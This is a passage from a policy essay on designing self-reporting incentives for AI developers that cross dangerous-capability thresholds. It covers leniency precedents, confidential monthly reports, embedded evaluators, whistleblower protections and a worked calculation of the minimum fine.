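The reduction in penalty for self-reporting has to match the chance of discovery. If companies can report a breach without any penalty, they have less reason to obey the rule. But most threshold rules don't make it an offence to build a capable model, so for AI this concern applies to the breaches a report may reveal, such as a missed test or unauthorised internal use.

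### What happened when regulators offered leniency

Antitrust authorities reserve the largest reward for the first to report. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward and cooperate can escape criminal prosecution, while the second can expect only a reduced penalty. Every member therefore has to worry that another will report first.

The Justice Department's original leniency policy, from 1978, attracted about one application a year. In 1993, the department made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that reported before an investigation began, and extended protection to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) estimated that the change raised the detection rate for cartels by about 60 per cent and cut their rate of formation by a similar amount. Nobody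 can count undetected cartels, so Miller inferred this from a jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the earlier level.

Leniency can also reward a company that has profited from a cartel for years. In 2016, the European Commission fined several truck makers a total of €2.9 billion for a cartel that lasted 14 years. MAN, a member that revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A company can also wait to confess until its cartel is falling apart. Partly to discourage this delay, the Justice Department has required leniency applicants since 2022 to report promptly after discovering the offence.

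Applications for cartel leniency have fallen in many countries since the mid-2010s, and lawyers often blame lawsuits from overcharged customers. An authority can waive its own fine, but it usually can't stop those lawsuits. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty protecting a developer that discloses from lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals that speed up.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine for any company that finds a violation through routine checks, reports it quickly (now within 21 days) and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm don't qualify.

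Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier study, they found that facilities were more likely to report after a recent inspection, so leniency seems to work best where companies expect scrutiny. However, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed under the programme were mostly minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often involved record-keeping rules.

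The Justice Department has a similar policy for foreign bribery. A company that reports itself, cooperates, fixes the problem and gives up its profits from the bribe will usually avoid prosecution. In 2019, the department declined to prosecute the technology company Cognizant over an alleged $2 million bribe in India, but charged two former executives. Companies might protect themselves by shifting blame onto individuals. The policy's effect on reporting is also hard to measure, since nobody knows how much bribery goes unreported.

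The EPA's approach suits AI better than the antitrust one. Members of a cartel share a secret that any of them can reveal, but Birch usually doesn't know that Alder has crossed a threshold and so can't report it. Rewarding only the first developer to report would create little fear of betrayal and would leave the second with less reason to report. The regulator should therefore offer the same terms to every developer.

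The antitrust "marker" is worth copying. A company can request one to hold its place in line for leniency while it finishes its own investigation. The 72-hour notice could work the same way, securing Alder's discount while Alder completes its tests.

### Reports that don't single out a developer

The regulator can start by having every large developer submit its dangerous-capability results on the same day each month, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anyone who saw a developer submit a report would then learn nothing about its models.

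Kitco's *NY Fed report warns discount window stigma may never go away* (2024) describes a similar proposal by New York Fed researchers for a newer lending facility. They suggested that the Fed consider requiring banks to borrow from it at random times, whether or not they needed money, so that stigma never formed. They did not suggest this for the discount window, where stigma already exists. By the same reasoning, monthly AI reports should begin well before the first crossing.

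A monthly schedule is too slow for an urgent danger, so the 72-hour notice is still necessary. Hu and Zhang's model suggests how that notice could acquire its own stigma. If developers send routine results to one office and urgent notices to another, the second office will receive only bad news, and any contact with it will look alarming. Developers should use the same secure channel and speak to the same officials for both. A short weekly call would make an unscheduled one less conspicuous.

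The regulator needs to know that the report came from Alder, but the public often doesn't. The regulator could announce in a monthly bulletin that at least one developer has a model able to break into well-defended networks, and tell network operators what to repair. Aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details and issues warnings about the hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

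Prompt reporting should reduce fines for related breaches but should not affect the hold. If Alder discovers that it tested its model two weeks late, the regulator could waive the fine for a report within 72 hours and halve it for a report within 30 days. Alder would still have to wait while outsiders tested the model.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Reducing the burden of reporting does little good if the regulator has almost no chance of discovering a concealed crossing. Outside evaluators working inside the company could raise that chance. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that it could check safety practices and report incidents. By November, he had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

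METR was the first evaluator to begin work under Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions, which warns the public while revealing less to rivals.

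METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended heavily on the missing evidence, but the removal makes those conclusions harder to check.

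OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will place six people in the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

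*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with banking supports the objection about authority, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't withdraw the supervisor's access.

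A threshold rule could give embedded evaluators a similar position. The regulator would appoint and pay them from a levy on all large developers, and the law would require them to report a crossing directly to the regulator. They should start work during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

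### Protection for staff who speak up

A developer that hides a test from its evaluators can hardly hide it from the people who ran it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies a general California statute as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier developers. The statute protects people who report a violation of the law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 narrows this gap for employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks. A legal duty to report threshold crossings would narrow it further, because concealing one would then be a violation that any employee could report.

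A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge that the bill meets most requirements for a strong law, but warn that it could leave out evaluators who work under contract and employees who report violations of state AI law. Leaving out contract evaluators would be especially damaging to a rule that relied on embedded evaluators. LawAI also warns that companies can undercut whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign, so the law should void any term that stops someone from contacting the regulator.

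Legislators have usually protected whistleblowers too late. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that the main American protections in finance followed the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 crisis. One of those laws, the Dodd–Frank Act, also entitles whistleblowers to 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in a successful case worth more than $1 million. An AI law could pay similar rewards, but it should reduce them for people who delay reporting so that the harm and the resulting fine will grow.

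### The reporting condition for a combined package

These measures affect different parts of the reporting condition, which requires a fine of at least C(1 − p)/p. In the earlier example, reporting cost Alder $740 million when it alone served the 60-day hold. Of that, $140 million arose because Alder's public report led Birch to release 20 days sooner.

The package first requires every developer to observe the same hold after it crosses the threshold. It then keeps reports confidential, but Birch still has a one-in-four chance of working out that Alder has crossed, so Alder's expected loss from Birch speeding up is $35 million. Finally, it improves detection. Suppose the regulator's checks would find 30 per cent of concealed crossings, embedded evaluators 40 per cent and whistleblowers 30 per cent. If these chances are independent, all three miss a crossing with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7,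 or about 0.3, so p, the probability of detection, rises to about 0.7.

| Measures in force | Cost of reporting (C) | Chance of discovery (p) | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on Alder alone, public report | $740 million | 0.3 | $1,730 million |
| Equal hold, public report | $320 million | 0.3 | $750 million |
| Equal hold, confidential report | $215 million | 0.3 | $500 million |
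| Equal hold, confidential report, evaluators and whistleblowers | $215 million | 0.7 | $92 million |

The necessary fine falls by about 95 per cent. If Alder also faces a $50 million fine for testing late, and the regulator waives it only for developers that report, that fine counts towards the $92 million. A separate $42 million fine for concealment would be enough.

The independence assumption is optimistic. A developer determined to deceive its evaluators would probably also tell fewer employees, which would lower the chance of a whistleblower. If p reached only 0.5, the fine would have to be $215 million. If the regulator usually discovered concealment only after Alder had lost its lead, the fine would have to be about $310 million even at p = 0.7. A legislature that adopts this package should therefore set the maximum fine well above $92 million.

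The package also reduces the incentive to avoid testing. If a test has an even chance of finding a crossing, the expected cost of testing and reporting any crossing found is $370 million under the first arrangement and about $108 million under the last. The lower figure is still a strong reason not to test, so the package doesn't replace a duty to test.

### Objections to secrecy and leniency

The most serious objection to confidential reports is that they may keep a warning from those who need it, such as hospitals. A bulletin that doesn't name the developer answers much of this objection, because a hospital needs to know which flaws to repair and seldom needs to know whose model found them. The regulator could also warn software makers and critical services privately before the bulletin appears.

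The regulator could keep Alder's name confidential until Alder releases the model or six months pass, whichever comes first. The Fed now identifies discount window borrowers after about two years, which would be far too slow for AI. Confidentiality should end sooner if the name would help people protect themselves. If the model is already on sale, customers need to know which product to restrict. If thieves have stolen it, investigators and likely targets may need details that identify Alder. A legislative committee should be able to see the reports before the public does, so that secrecy doesn't also hide a regulator's failure to act.

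Another objection is that anonymity gives little protection in such a small field. If there are six developers and each is equally likely to have crossed, an outsider has a one-in-six chance of guessing which one did. A rival can rule itself out, so its chance is one in five. In practice, most people in the industry have a good idea of who is ahead, so their guesses are much more likely to be right. Birch may also speed up because it learns that someone has succeeded, even if it never finds out who.

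The regulator can make it harder to guess which developer crossed the threshold by publishing on fixed dates and leaving out test scores and the day of the crossing. But it should plan for competitors to identify the developer anyway. If Birch always identifies Alder and releases 20 days sooner, the necessary fine with equal holds and p at 0.7 rises from $92 million to $137 million, still less than a tenth of the original $1,730 million. Equal holds and better detection therefore matter more than anonymity, and a drafter who can't guarantee confidentiality should still adopt both.

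Leniency could let a developer behave recklessly and then escape punishment by confessing. The regulator can limit this risk by adopting the EPA's exclusions. Alder might avoid a fine for a late test or an incomplete record, but not for deliberately disabling a safeguard or repeating the same breach. It should also have to give up any profit it made by breaking the rule, and anyone it harmed should remain free to sue.

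Many reports of trivial violations could still give a misleading picture of compliance. Embedded evaluators can help the regulator detect this by comparing what a developer reports with what they see inside the company. If Alder reports 30 cases of missing paperwork while its evaluators find two undisclosed threshold crossings, it should lose its discount on all 30.
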